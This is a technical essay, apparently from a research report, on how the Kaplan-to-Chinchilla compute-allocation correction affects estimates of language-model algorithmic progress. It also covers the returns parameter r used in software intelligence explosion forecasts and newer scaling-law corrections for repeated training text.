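The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP could apply to either the older or the newer method. In M(C), it applies to the older one. But the published lines give a gain close to 1,300× only if the budget applies to the transformer, in which case a matching LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If it applies to the LSTM instead, the same lines give a gain of about 230×. Applying the budget to the newer method would also raise the Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction from 3.7× to about 7×. When a gain depends on scale, an analyst has to state the budget, the reference algorithm and which of the two methods the budget applies to.

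### Does the eight-month rate contain the correction?

Although Ho's trend covers 2022, in principle it leaves out the gain from a better split of compute between N and D, because the regression takes N and D as separate inputs. If the formula describes models well, Gopher and Chinchilla are two points on the same surface, and Chinchilla's lower loss follows from its different N and D, so none of the improvement is attributed to the time trend.

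Ho and colleagues also calculated the rate in a way that makes this clearer. They worked out how much doubling compute would lower the loss if the developer chose the best N and D under the fitted formula, then found that algorithms took 8.6 months to deliver the same improvement. This figure describes the progress available to a developer who already splits the budget well and so gains nothing from correcting the split.

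In practice the separation is less clean, because the fitted exponents are so small. Hoffmann's experiments put α and β at roughly 0.3 to 0.4, while the regression estimates 0.068 and 0.040. With these values, going from Gopher to Chinchilla raises the size penalty by about 10%, since the model is a quarter as large, and lowers the data penalty by about 6%, since it was trained on 4.7 times as much text. The formula would therefore predict an improvement only if Gopher's data penalty were at least 1.65 times its size penalty. If the smallest model and dataset in the sample had about a million parameters and a million tokens, the two penalties are roughly equal, and the formula predicts that Chinchilla should be slightly worse than Gopher. Chinchilla was better, so the regression would attribute some of its advantage to the time trend or to unexplained error.

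This probably adds little to the trend, because it is a factor of about two that affects only a few large models at the end of an eleven-year sample. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and at most of those budgets the two allocations differ little. The sample begins in 2012, and few of its models can have come out after March 2022. The regression also counts D as the size of the dataset without repeats, so for older models trained on the same text many times, its ratio of tokens to parameters isn't the one in Chinchilla's rule.

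Epoch AI's statement that the correction was worth 8 to 16 months of progress does not contradict this. Ho and colleagues calculated the saving from the two scaling laws, separately from the trend, as a factor of 2 to 4. At the trend's rate of one doubling every eight months, that is equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress, but nobody found that the correction contributed those months to the trend. An analyst who subtracts them from the eight-month rate may be removing a gain that hardly contributed to it.

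Ho's team has published its data and code, so one could test this fairly directly by refitting the regression without the models that followed the new advice and seeing whether the rate changes. With an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, though, a small change would be hard to detect.

### Tracking compute to a fixed score

A simpler method does include the gain from the correction. The analyst chooses a level of performance, finds later models that reach it with less compute, and measures how fast the required compute falls. The calculation uses only total compute, so it counts the full saving from a better split between model size and training data.

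As a check, Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly the compute needed to match particular models fell. It halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, every 6.9 months for Gopher and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, a model from 2019. The correction could matter most for Gopher. By the refitted formula, a better split halves the compute needed to reach Gopher's loss. At 6.9 months each, about three and a half halvings fit into two years. Without that one, there would be two and a half, and the halving time would be nearer to 10 months. The correction explains much less of the trend for GPT-2's performance, because it saves little compute at the budgets involved.

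Overtraining has the opposite effect, making measured progress look smaller. Llama 3 8B used about 5.5 times as much compute as it would have needed to reach the same loss with the best split between model size and data. That offsets nearly two and a half halvings in required compute. A plot that mixes models trained for low loss with models trained for cheap serving therefore understates the training efficiency developers could have achieved.

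Replacing N and D with total compute in Ho's regression and comparing the two rates does not isolate the correction. Ho's team fitted that version and got doubling times of one to five months, but its average squared error on held-out models was about 0.72, compared with 0.05 for the main version. The ratio of parameters to training data varies in the sample by more than five orders of magnitude, and a formula that uses only compute treats all these models as equally well balanced. The difference between the two rates mostly reflects the poor fit that results.

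Another weakness of fixed thresholds is that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the threshold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to classify 60% of a standard set of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. Gains that grow with scale would produce this pattern, but so might a shortage of models with high accuracy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale of capability, also finds a very wide range of rates by direct comparison, but it has too few starting models of different sizes to show whether the rate depends on compute.

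### Hidden differences between laboratories

Ho's regression assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains why this assumption could bias the result in either direction.

If the laboratories with the best methods also collect the most text, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect on loss to the text. It then overestimates β and, since the rate of progress is h/β, underestimates progress. If laboratories with better methods collect less text because they need less to stay ahead, the regression underestimates β and overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and years from Ho's sample and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and the amount of text was 0.5,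 and 93% when it was −0.5.

The low exponent in Ho's regression is a sign that the regression overestimates the rate of progress. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, roughly nine times the regression's 0.04, so as a first pass Whitfill suggests that the estimated rate might be nine times too high. He adds that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho's team, for example, attributes the discrepancy to the range of model sizes in the sample.

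A factor of nine is hard to believe. Dividing the growth rate by nine would shrink a total gain of 22,000× to about 3×, but Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone was worth about 7×, and Gundlach's experiments found a larger gain than that even at tiny scale. The bias could still be serious at a fraction of that size. Any bias in the exponents would also affect how the regression divides credit between N, D and time.

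### Is the trend an artefact?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes asks the reader to imagine that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only their budgets until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grew tenfold as models became larger, Ho's method would record an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or about 39% a year. Byrnes thinks only the transformer and the Chinchilla correction produced gains that grow with scale, and that all other changes to the core algorithm since 2018 were worth perhaps 10×. An earlier version of the essay put this figure at 3 to 5×, but he raised it after readers objected.

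The thought experiment is sound, but it may not describe Ho's data. Byrnes relies entirely on Gundlach's study here, including its long extrapolation. Ho's team also tested versions of the regression that gave transformers their own exponents or let the exponents change over time. If a steeper transformer line had been driving the trend, these versions should have predicted held-out models better than the main one, but they did not. The data may be too noisy to show the effect, however, since most of the sample lies in a range of compute where different scaling laws look alike.

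The correction is also a poor second example of Byrnes's point. He needs a gain that the regression attributes to the passage of time, but the split of compute between parameters and data enters the regression through N and D.

The essay itself contains evidence of progress that growing budgets cannot explain. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better training text for 8. Without the hardware factor, the gain is 100×, equivalent to costs halving every 13 months. Using the chips more efficiently doesn't reduce the number of operations, so leaving that out too gives a 40× reduction in operations, or a halving every 16 months. These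 are rough guesses, and well-chosen training text improves scores on knowledge tests more than it improves the loss. But the budget fell over those seven years, so scale dependence cannot have produced the gain.

Forethought reaches a similar rate from the preprint of Gundlach's study. Its reconstructed efficiency doubles about every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with about every 7 months when budgets grow as they did from 2017 to 2025. The agreement with nanochat is partly coincidental, since nearly all of Forethought's slower rate comes from the switch to transformers, and GPT-2 was already a transformer. Forethought also points to studies in which mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by 7× or even 20×, with the saving still growing with compute. If those studies are right, Gundlach's team misclassified one of its main scale-independent gains, and even more of the measured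 progress depends on budgets.

Better data is the main rival explanation. In a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter essay, one of the researchers behind Ho's study accepts that scale dependence and better data both played a large part, and calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating. He notes that capabilities rose in the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale dependence but not by better data. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that did far better on MMLU with about the same training compute. The difference implies a gain of 2 to 5× a year that didn't come from more compute.

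The published estimates in that Epoch AI essay range from 1.1× to 300× a year. The author's best guess, which includes the training that follows the main run, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. If the Chinchilla correction gave a factor of two, spread over the two years between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, it would come to about 1.4× a year, which is small compared with that uncertainty. Only an analyst who measures over those few years, or who uses Kaplan's written rule as the reference, would see it as a large part of the trend.

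## Does counting corrections raise or lower the estimated returns to research?

Counting the correction raises the estimated returns parameter, r, if the data contain it. Removing a one-off gain of 1.6× from a three-year record of progress lowers an r of 1.2 to about 1.0, and removing a gain of 3.7× would lower it to 0.7. The effect is much smaller over nine years. However, most published estimates of r come from data affected little or not at all by the correction, so subtracting it from them would be a mistake. For a forecast with a fixed supply of chips, the most suitable rule is to treat the correction as one of a series of rare large gains and average it over the time between them.

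### The equation behind r

Estimates of r rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. With Q for software efficiency and R for the amount of research under way at a given moment, it is

(dQ/dt)/Q = θ × R^λ / Q^φ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time, and a value below 1 means they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. Economists usually write φ as β, which is unrelated to the β in Hoffmann's loss formula. The constant θ only sets the units. The returns parameter is r = λ/φ.

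The simplest way to estimate r follows directly. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, the left side is constant, so R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as Q^φ. Hence λ times the growth rate of research equals φ times the growth rate of efficiency, and

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

When research grows at a constant percentage rate, cumulative research grows at the same rate. The ratio is therefore also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

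The equation also gives the threshold for acceleration. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research input is proportional to efficiency. Replacing R with Q makes the right side proportional to Q^(λ−φ), which rises with Q only if λ is larger than φ, that is, if r is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that this model treats thinking as the only input. If progress also depends on experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need, the model overstates the case for acceleration.

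If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 11% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and 35% more if r is 0.7. Progress would still be fast by ordinary standards in the slower case. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Estimates from chess, vision and other software

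Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The last column shows the result of simply dividing the two growth rates.

| Field and period | Growth in efficiency | r | 90% interval | Growth rates divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
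| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

Chess has by far the best data. The open-source engine Stockfish has 255 measurements of playing strength, which the researchers converted into equivalent savings in computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests of proposed changes completed each day on Fishtest, the project's testing platform. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.55) by that of input (0.23, or 23% a year) gives 2.4. Fitting the whole equation to the series gives about a third of that.

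For each of the other four fields, the researchers had only an average growth rate of efficiency. They measured research input by counting the authors who had published on the subject, and combined both figures with broad starting assumptions about λ and φ. Some of the growth rates are rough. The one for SAT solvers is based on a remark in a paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

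Chess also offers a precedent for handling a one-off gain. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues kept the jump in the data and treated it as a rare event rather than as steady progress. They fitted a random process that allows occasional large upward steps, because a process without such steps can bias the estimates of λ and φ. Even so, their fitted model seldom produces a jump of that size.

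Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight and considers an r above 1 for software plausible but unproven. Other forecasts have used somewhat higher figures. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a default of 1.25, citing the estimates by Erdil and colleagues.

### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, starts from the vision estimate and adjusts it for a world in which AI does all the research with a fixed amount of compute.

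| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also buy more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to explore (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

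They then let r lie anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with equal probability on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1. Most of the adjustments are judgements. The doubling in the second row, for example, is a compromise between a factor of 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and one of 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact figures.

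*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches nearly the same value in fewer steps. It estimates that the amount of work AI can do with fixed compute, on tasks it can already perform, grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two rates, in logarithms, is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli's model has a second condition for acceleration, that AI systems learn new research tasks fast enough, which is more likely to hold. The paper also lists an estimate by Ho and Whitfill of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

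These central values are so close to 1 that small changes in measured progress matter. Removing a 1.2× gain from a three-year record would lower Tadepalli's figure to 1. He calculates that knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing all his other inputs combined.

### Taking the correction out

Suppose that software efficiency doubles every 8 months and r is 1.2. The two figures fit together reasonably well, since dividing an 8-month doubling rate by Tadepalli's growth in staff also gives 1.2. Over three years:

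- Efficiency doubles 36/8 = 4.5 times.
- Cumulative research doubles 4.5/1.2 = 3.75 times.
- A one-off gain of 3.7×, the figure that Gundlach and colleagues give for the correction, accounts for log₂ 3.7 = 1.9 of the doublings in efficiency.
- The other 2.6 doublings, divided by 3.75, give an r of 0.70.

The table repeats this for GPT-3's gain of 1.6× and for a factor of 2, the best single figure for the large models of the time. The last column also starts from an r of 1.2, but uses the longer record behind Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000× gain over nine years, or 14.4 doublings.

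| Gain removed | Doublings removed | r from three years | r from nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1.6× | 0.7 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| 2× | 1.0 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3.7× | 1.9 | 0.70 | 1.04 |

With three years of data, removing a one-off gain of more than about 1.7× brings r below 1. With nine years of data, the gain would have to exceed 5× to do so, which is more than any estimate for GPT-3, Gopher or PaLM as their developers built them.

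The effect on a forecast is smaller than the change in the central value suggests, because r is so uncertain. Scaling Davidson and Houlden's whole range down in proportion to the three-year results lowers the chance that r exceeds 1 from 58% to 51% for a gain of 1.6×, to 47% for 2× and to 34% for 3.7×. Acceleration therefore remains a serious possibility even with the largest gain.

These reductions are valid only if the measured trend contains the gain, and for most published values of r it doesn't. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 comes from computer vision, so a mistake in how developers divided compute between the size of language models and the amount of training text could not have raised it. The same is true of the values for the other fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, and therefore of the default in GATE. Ho and colleagues studied language models, but their regression takes N and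 D as separate inputs, so its 8-month trend probably contains little of the correction. The subtraction mainly suits estimates that track the total compute needed to reach a fixed score in the years around 2022.

### What makes r too high

If the trend includes the correction, the most direct error is to project that trend forward. Tadepalli himself lists the correction and the removal of duplicated text from training data among the easy gains that AI research has already used up. With a constant φ, the equation represents this exhaustion as smooth. A large one-off gain late in the record can therefore make the fitted equation show research barely getting harder.

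An analyst can make a larger error by crediting researchers with gains that came from bigger budgets. Measured against Kaplan's written rule, the correction's apparent value grows by about 1.6× a year as budgets rise, even without new ideas. Using Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, that alone would add about 0.5 to r. A forecast at fixed compute should leave out all of this growth, because it stops when budgets stop growing.

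Growing budgets also pay for more experiments, and an analyst who counts only researchers misses this input. Davidson and Houlden's model combines the two, and in their median case each has a weight of one half. Once compute is fixed, only the researchers' half can grow. Under these assumptions, the returns parameter becomes

r = growth of efficiency / (growth of staff + growth of experiment compute)

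If compute for experiments grew as fast as training budgets, at 4.1× a year, Tadepalli's figures would give an r of 0.92/(0.86 + 1.41), or 0.41. Davidson and Houlden reply that the most informative experiments use about as much compute as the largest models, so developers cannot run more of them as budgets rise. If the number of useful experiments has not grown, the second term in the denominator disappears and r is 1.07 again. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate from 4 to 3 to account for this problem, which is much closer to assuming no growth in experiments than to assuming growth of 4.1× a year. The assumption about growth in experiments affects r more than any plausible treatment of the correction.

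Davidson and Houlden separately lower their estimate of r to account for growth in hardware. As budgets grew, researchers could look for methods that work only at scales nobody had tried, and pick the easiest improvements at each new scale. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching at the same scale. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI's statistical model gives a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI tracked the compute needed to match one fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. Progress at 9/16 of the original rate reduces r from 3 to 1.7.

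The size of this cut is doubtful. The two studies used different methods and covered different years, so the gap between 9 and 16 months may not come from scale. Holding performance fixed also differs from holding hardware fixed, because the compute needed for the same performance keeps falling. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and suggest that progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster. Forethought's reconstruction for language models gives a similar ratio (7 months to 13), but it relies on a long extrapolation from very small experiments.

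If the cut is roughly right, it already covers some of the inflation from gains like the correction, because the value of those gains depends on scale. The final reduction of 0.5 also allows for easy gains running out. An analyst who makes both adjustments and then subtracts the correction risks counting the same problem twice.

### What makes r too low

Excluding the correction can instead make the estimate of r too low. The estimate compares results with effort, so removing a result while still counting the research that produced it makes research look less productive than it was.

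In the three-year example, removing a gain of 1.6× would leave r unchanged only if the analyst also removed about a third of all the research effort accumulated by the end. For a gain of 3.7×, the share would be two thirds. The Chinchilla paper has 22 authors. Even counting the researchers who worked on related questions, it is hard to believe that anything near a third of the field's effort went into working out how to divide budgets between parameters and text. The correction took little effort for the gain it produced, so leaving it out lowers r.

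The objection is stronger if the research effort includes failed projects. Researchers don't know in advance which of their ideas will save compute, so the work on the many that save none is part of the effort needed to find the few that save a lot. An analyst who picks out the most successful project afterwards and counts only its own staff understates that effort. No published estimate of r separates the effort in this way, so the analyst usually has to keep all the research in the denominator, which makes r somewhat too low.

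Removing only the large successes introduces a similar bias. Gains from individual changes are very uneven, and most of those that Gundlach and colleagues studied were worth less than 1.5×. An analyst who removes Chinchilla only because it is unrepeatable would have to remove the transformer too, and those two steps make up 88% of Gundlach's reconstructed progress on a logarithmic scale. Removing both would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.14, which would describe a field that makes only small improvements, unlike AI research. An analyst therefore needs a reason to remove the correction that doesn't apply to every other large success, and the best available one is that a recipe correction can save only a limited amount of compute.

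Overtraining lowers the estimate of r when an analyst measures progress by training compute. The extra training of Llama 3 8B, for example, hides about 2.5 doublings. If a three-year record with 4.5 real doublings ended with such a model, the analyst would count only two, and the estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to 0.54.

Overtraining can raise r when an analyst measures progress by the cost of running models, as Tadepalli mainly does. Llama 3 8B needs 4.2 times less compute per served token than a training-compute-optimal model with the same loss. If developers had switched from compute-optimal models to ones like Llama 3 8B during a three-year record, Tadepalli's method would add about 0.56 to r, even though they could have made that trade at the start. The actual effect on his estimate is probably smaller, because his main data come from open models over a short period, and many developers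 were overtraining such models from the start. He also pools the result with three estimates of training efficiency, where overtraining lowers r.

The compute needed to run a model is the right measure for how many automated researchers a fixed set of chips can support, but the extra training also uses those chips. To find out how much overtraining helps, an analyst would have to add the compute for training and running the model at the level of use expected in the forecast.

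### Was the 2020 advice negative progress?

If the correction only reversed a loss that Kaplan's advice had caused, an analyst could count both the loss and the gain, and the two would cancel. The result then depends on which years the analyst includes. Suppose that r would be 1.2 without this episode, that efficiency otherwise doubles every 8 months, and that the advice first halved efficiency and the correction then doubled it.

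| Record | Doublings of efficiency | Doublings of research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2019 to start of 2022 (loss only) | 3.5 | 3.75 | 0.93 |
| Start of 2021 to start of 2024 (recovery only) | 5.5 | 3.75 | 1.47 |
| Start of 2019 to start of 2024 (both) | 7.5 | 6.25 | 1.20 |

An analyst whose record is long enough to include both the loss and the recovery doesn't need to adjust anything, which is a good reason to use long records. Removing the correction while leaving the earlier loss in the data would wrongly lower the estimate of r.

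Some estimation methods cannot handle a drop in efficiency, though. Erdil and colleagues point out that their regression version of the equation works only if efficiency rises between every pair of measurements. If efficiency drops temporarily, the analyst needs either a version that allows random ups and downs or measurements far enough apart to skip the drop.

A harder problem is that developers may not have been splitting compute well before Kaplan's advice. Taken at face value, the refitted formula implies that, with the best split, RoBERTa-Large, which predates that advice, could have reached the same loss with about 11 times less compute, and GPT-3 with only 1.6 times less. If RoBERTa-Large was typical, Kaplan's advice improved on earlier practice, even though it went too far, and the 2022 correction was a further gain.

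That factor of 11 is not reliable, because RoBERTa-Large learned a different task, saw its training text many times and had a ratio of tokens to parameters far beyond the range of the data behind the formula. But Kaplan's remark about typical practice at the time supports the same conclusion. The 2020 advice may have caused a loss equal to the later gain, but without measurements of how well balanced typical models were before 2020, there is no firm basis for assuming that it did.

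### Count, exclude or spread

An analyst can leave the correction in a record of progress, take it out, or spread it over a longer period. Spreading it means assuming that a gain of this size recurs occasionally and counting only the share that corresponds to the record's length. If one arrives every nine years, for example, a three-year record gets a third of it. The table compares the three options for the example with 4.5 doublings in three years.

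| Rule | r with a gain of 1.6× | r with a gain of 2× | r with a gain of 3.7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of it | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Spread it over nine years | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Exclude it | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Counting every gain, including corrections, is right for a history of what research achieved. Developers who had been following the old advice did save compute, and finding that saving took real work. Using this rule to forecast, though, means assuming that a gain as large as Chinchilla's will arrive in every three-year period.

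Excluding the correction makes sense for a narrower question, such as how fast efficiency would grow if researchers found only the usual small improvements. The resulting estimate is a useful lower bound, but using it as a central forecast is too pessimistic, because that means assuming researchers will never find a comparable gain again.

For a forecast at fixed compute, spreading is the best of the three. The correction itself will produce no further gains, but automated researchers might find other mistakes or make other rare discoveries, and the forecast should include these at their likely rate. Erdil and colleagues apply a more formal version of this rule to the jump in Stockfish. The forecast should also value each gain at the fixed compute budget. A gain that depends on scale can still be large at that budget, but it won't keep growing.

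This rule is limited because one event is weak evidence of how often such events occur. The other two rules amount to extreme guesses about the interval, since counting everything assumes a similar gain every three years and excluding the correction assumes none. In the example, with a gain of 2×, r stays above 1 if another gain of that size occurs at least once every 12 years. With a gain of 3.7×, one would have to occur about every 5 years, because more of the measured progress came from the one-off gain. Once AI systems do the research, the interval should be measured in doublings of cumulative research instead of years, since they might do decades of work in months. At the example's rate of research, 12 years correspond to 15 doublings and 5 years to about 6.

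## Do corrections of this kind run out?

The gain from any single correction runs out quickly. Once a developer's model is within about 25% of the best size for its compute budget, a better split between parameters and text saves only about 2% of the compute. But new corrections have kept appearing since 2022, because developers now also have to decide how often to repeat scarce text and how much compute to use for reinforcement learning. If the stock of chips were fixed, there would probably be fewer corrections to find. New methods would still introduce settings that developers could get wrong, but Kaplan's error came to waste a lot of compute only because budgets grew far beyond the range his team had tested.

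### How little is left near the best split

Suppose a developer builds a model k times larger than the best size for the budget. The amount of text shrinks by the same factor, so the size penalty in Hoffmann's formula falls by a factor of k^α and the data penalty rises by a factor of k^β. For a very small error the two changes cancel, because that is the condition that defines the best split. What remains grows with the square of the error:

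proportional rise in the total penalty ≈ (α × β/2) × (ln k)²

At the best split, the total penalty falls with compute as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Dividing by that exponent converts the higher loss into wasted compute. If W is the factor by which the developer's compute exceeds what the best split would need for the same loss, then

ln W ≈ ((α + β)/2) × (ln k)²

The constants A, B and E and the budget all drop out. The table gives W, calculated from the full formula with the refitted constants.

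| Model size relative to the best | Compute relative to the best split (W) |
|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.003× |
| 1.25× | 1.02× |
| 1.5× | 1.06× |
| 2× | 1.19× |
| 4× | 1.9× |
| 8× | 4.2× |

Gopher was roughly four times the optimal size. Halving that error on a logarithmic scale, to twice the optimal size, would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.6. Halving it again would have saved a further factor of 1.14, and a third halving only 1.03. Models that are too small by the same factors waste about as much compute.

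The flat bottom of the curve also limits how much compute researchers could still save by pinning down the best ratio. At budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP and above, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues allows 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A developer who uses 20 when the true optimum is 4 builds a model 2.2 times too small and needs about 25% more compute than necessary. If the true optimum is 40, the waste is about 4%. The bias that Czech and colleagues found in 2026 wastes an estimated 6.5% of a budget, or about a tenth of a doubling, compared with roughly a full doubling for the 2022 correction.

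### Fishing out and ceilings

Economists have measured the same tendency on a much larger scale. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. They found that it fell in almost every field they examined, from crop yields to computer chips. By the 2010s, doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

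This is fishing out, but it does not imply an r below 1. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over 4 times, so the simple ratio of growth rates gives an r of about 5. Progress can stay fast even as ideas get much harder to find, as long as further doublings of chip density remain possible and the research for them is funded.

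The gains from a single allocation problem do run out. Correcting GPT-3's split between parameters and training data was worth about 0.7 of a doubling, and further research on that split could not produce the same gain again. A field that worked only on this problem would see its r fall towards zero. Whether corrections as a class run out therefore depends more on how often new problems appear than on how fast researchers use up each one.

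Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that engineering tailored to one set of chips and one training set-up has a ceiling, because developers cannot use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit. He guesses that such work might improve a rough first version by 20×, and that perhaps 3× would remain to be gained many months later. He treats the Chinchilla correction separately, as the one case in which developers had not kept the transformer's settings close to their best values. But his reasoning also applies to that correction, because developers cannot improve on the best split of compute between model size and training data.

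Byrnes also observes that this engineering never ends, because the set-up keeps changing, and that much of it only restores efficiency that the latest change had reduced. Corrections can also restore lost efficiency. If each one only recovers what the last round of growth took away, researchers may keep making them forever without raising efficiency above its previous maximum.

### How often should a model reread its text?

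The best-documented new correction concerns repeated text. Compute has been growing faster than the supply of good text, so some developers train on the same text several times. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues extended Hoffmann's formula to cover this and advised developers who are short of text to use extra compute to train smaller models for more passes over the data.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, reach the opposite conclusion. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 16 passes over the same text. Muennighoff's formula lets repeated text become worthless but never harmful, whereas in these runs too much repetition raised the loss. The simplest version of their own formula adds a penalty for this:

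L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and P is a constant that they fit to the data. The penalty rises with model size, which seems to favour small models. But a developer with a fixed budget can give a larger model fewer passes. Since C ≈ 6 × N × U × (1 + R), the penalty works out as

P × (C/(6U) − N)/U

which falls as N grows. With both compute and text fixed, a larger model therefore suffers less from repetition. The version that Lovelace and colleagues use for their recommendations adds exponents to this penalty, because each extra pass did more damage than the one before.

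They then trained the models each formula recommends. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Budget (FLOP) | Advice | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 2023 | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 2026 | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2023 | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
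| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2026 | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Under the 2023 advice, doubling the compute made the model worse. The new advice gave a better model with half the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain at the larger budget is more than 2. That is at least as large as the gain from correcting GPT-3's split, and it comes from comparing trained models rather than from a formula. At the smaller budget, the difference in loss is about 0.01, which could be chance. Like the Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction, this one is worth more at larger budgets.

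The gain may be much smaller in practice. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had about one unique token for every four parameters, an extreme shortage compared with the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for an 8-billion-parameter model. The 2023 advice is more relevant to specialised text, such as mathematics or languages with little written material, where text can be very scarce relative to the available compute. There is also no sign that the leading laboratories followed it.

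The error arose because Muennighoff's team took the basic constants in its formula from a fit to Hoffmann's runs. According to Lovelace and colleagues, these constants explain only 71% of the variation among the team's own 29 runs without repetition, compared with 99% for constants fitted to those runs. An extra term in the 2023 formula, meant to describe models too large for their data, mostly compensated for the poor constants. With better constants, that term almost vanishes, and the old data support the new advice. Researchers can therefore introduce an error into one scaling law by reusing part of another that doesn't fit their own models.

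New training settings can also change the recommended model size and number of passes. Weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, reduces the harm from repeating data. Raising it to ten times the usual strength cut the constant P by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, this moved the recommendation from 3 billion parameters and 2 passes to 1 billion parameters and 6 passes, partly back towards the 2023 advice. Perplexity fell from 23.1 to 20.3.

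*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) supports the main finding with separate experiments. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes over the data fell from 15.3 for a model with 127 million parameters to 3.6 for one with 2 billion. Models of 59 million parameters or fewer showed no clear harm even after 64 passes. A researcher who tested only models that small could easily conclude that repetition is safe.

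### Splitting compute between two kinds of training

Reinforcement learning has created another allocation problem. After the main training on text, called pretraining, developers let the model attempt problems with checkable answers and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. They must divide their compute between this stage and pretraining, and neither Kaplan's rule nor Hoffmann's covers that choice.

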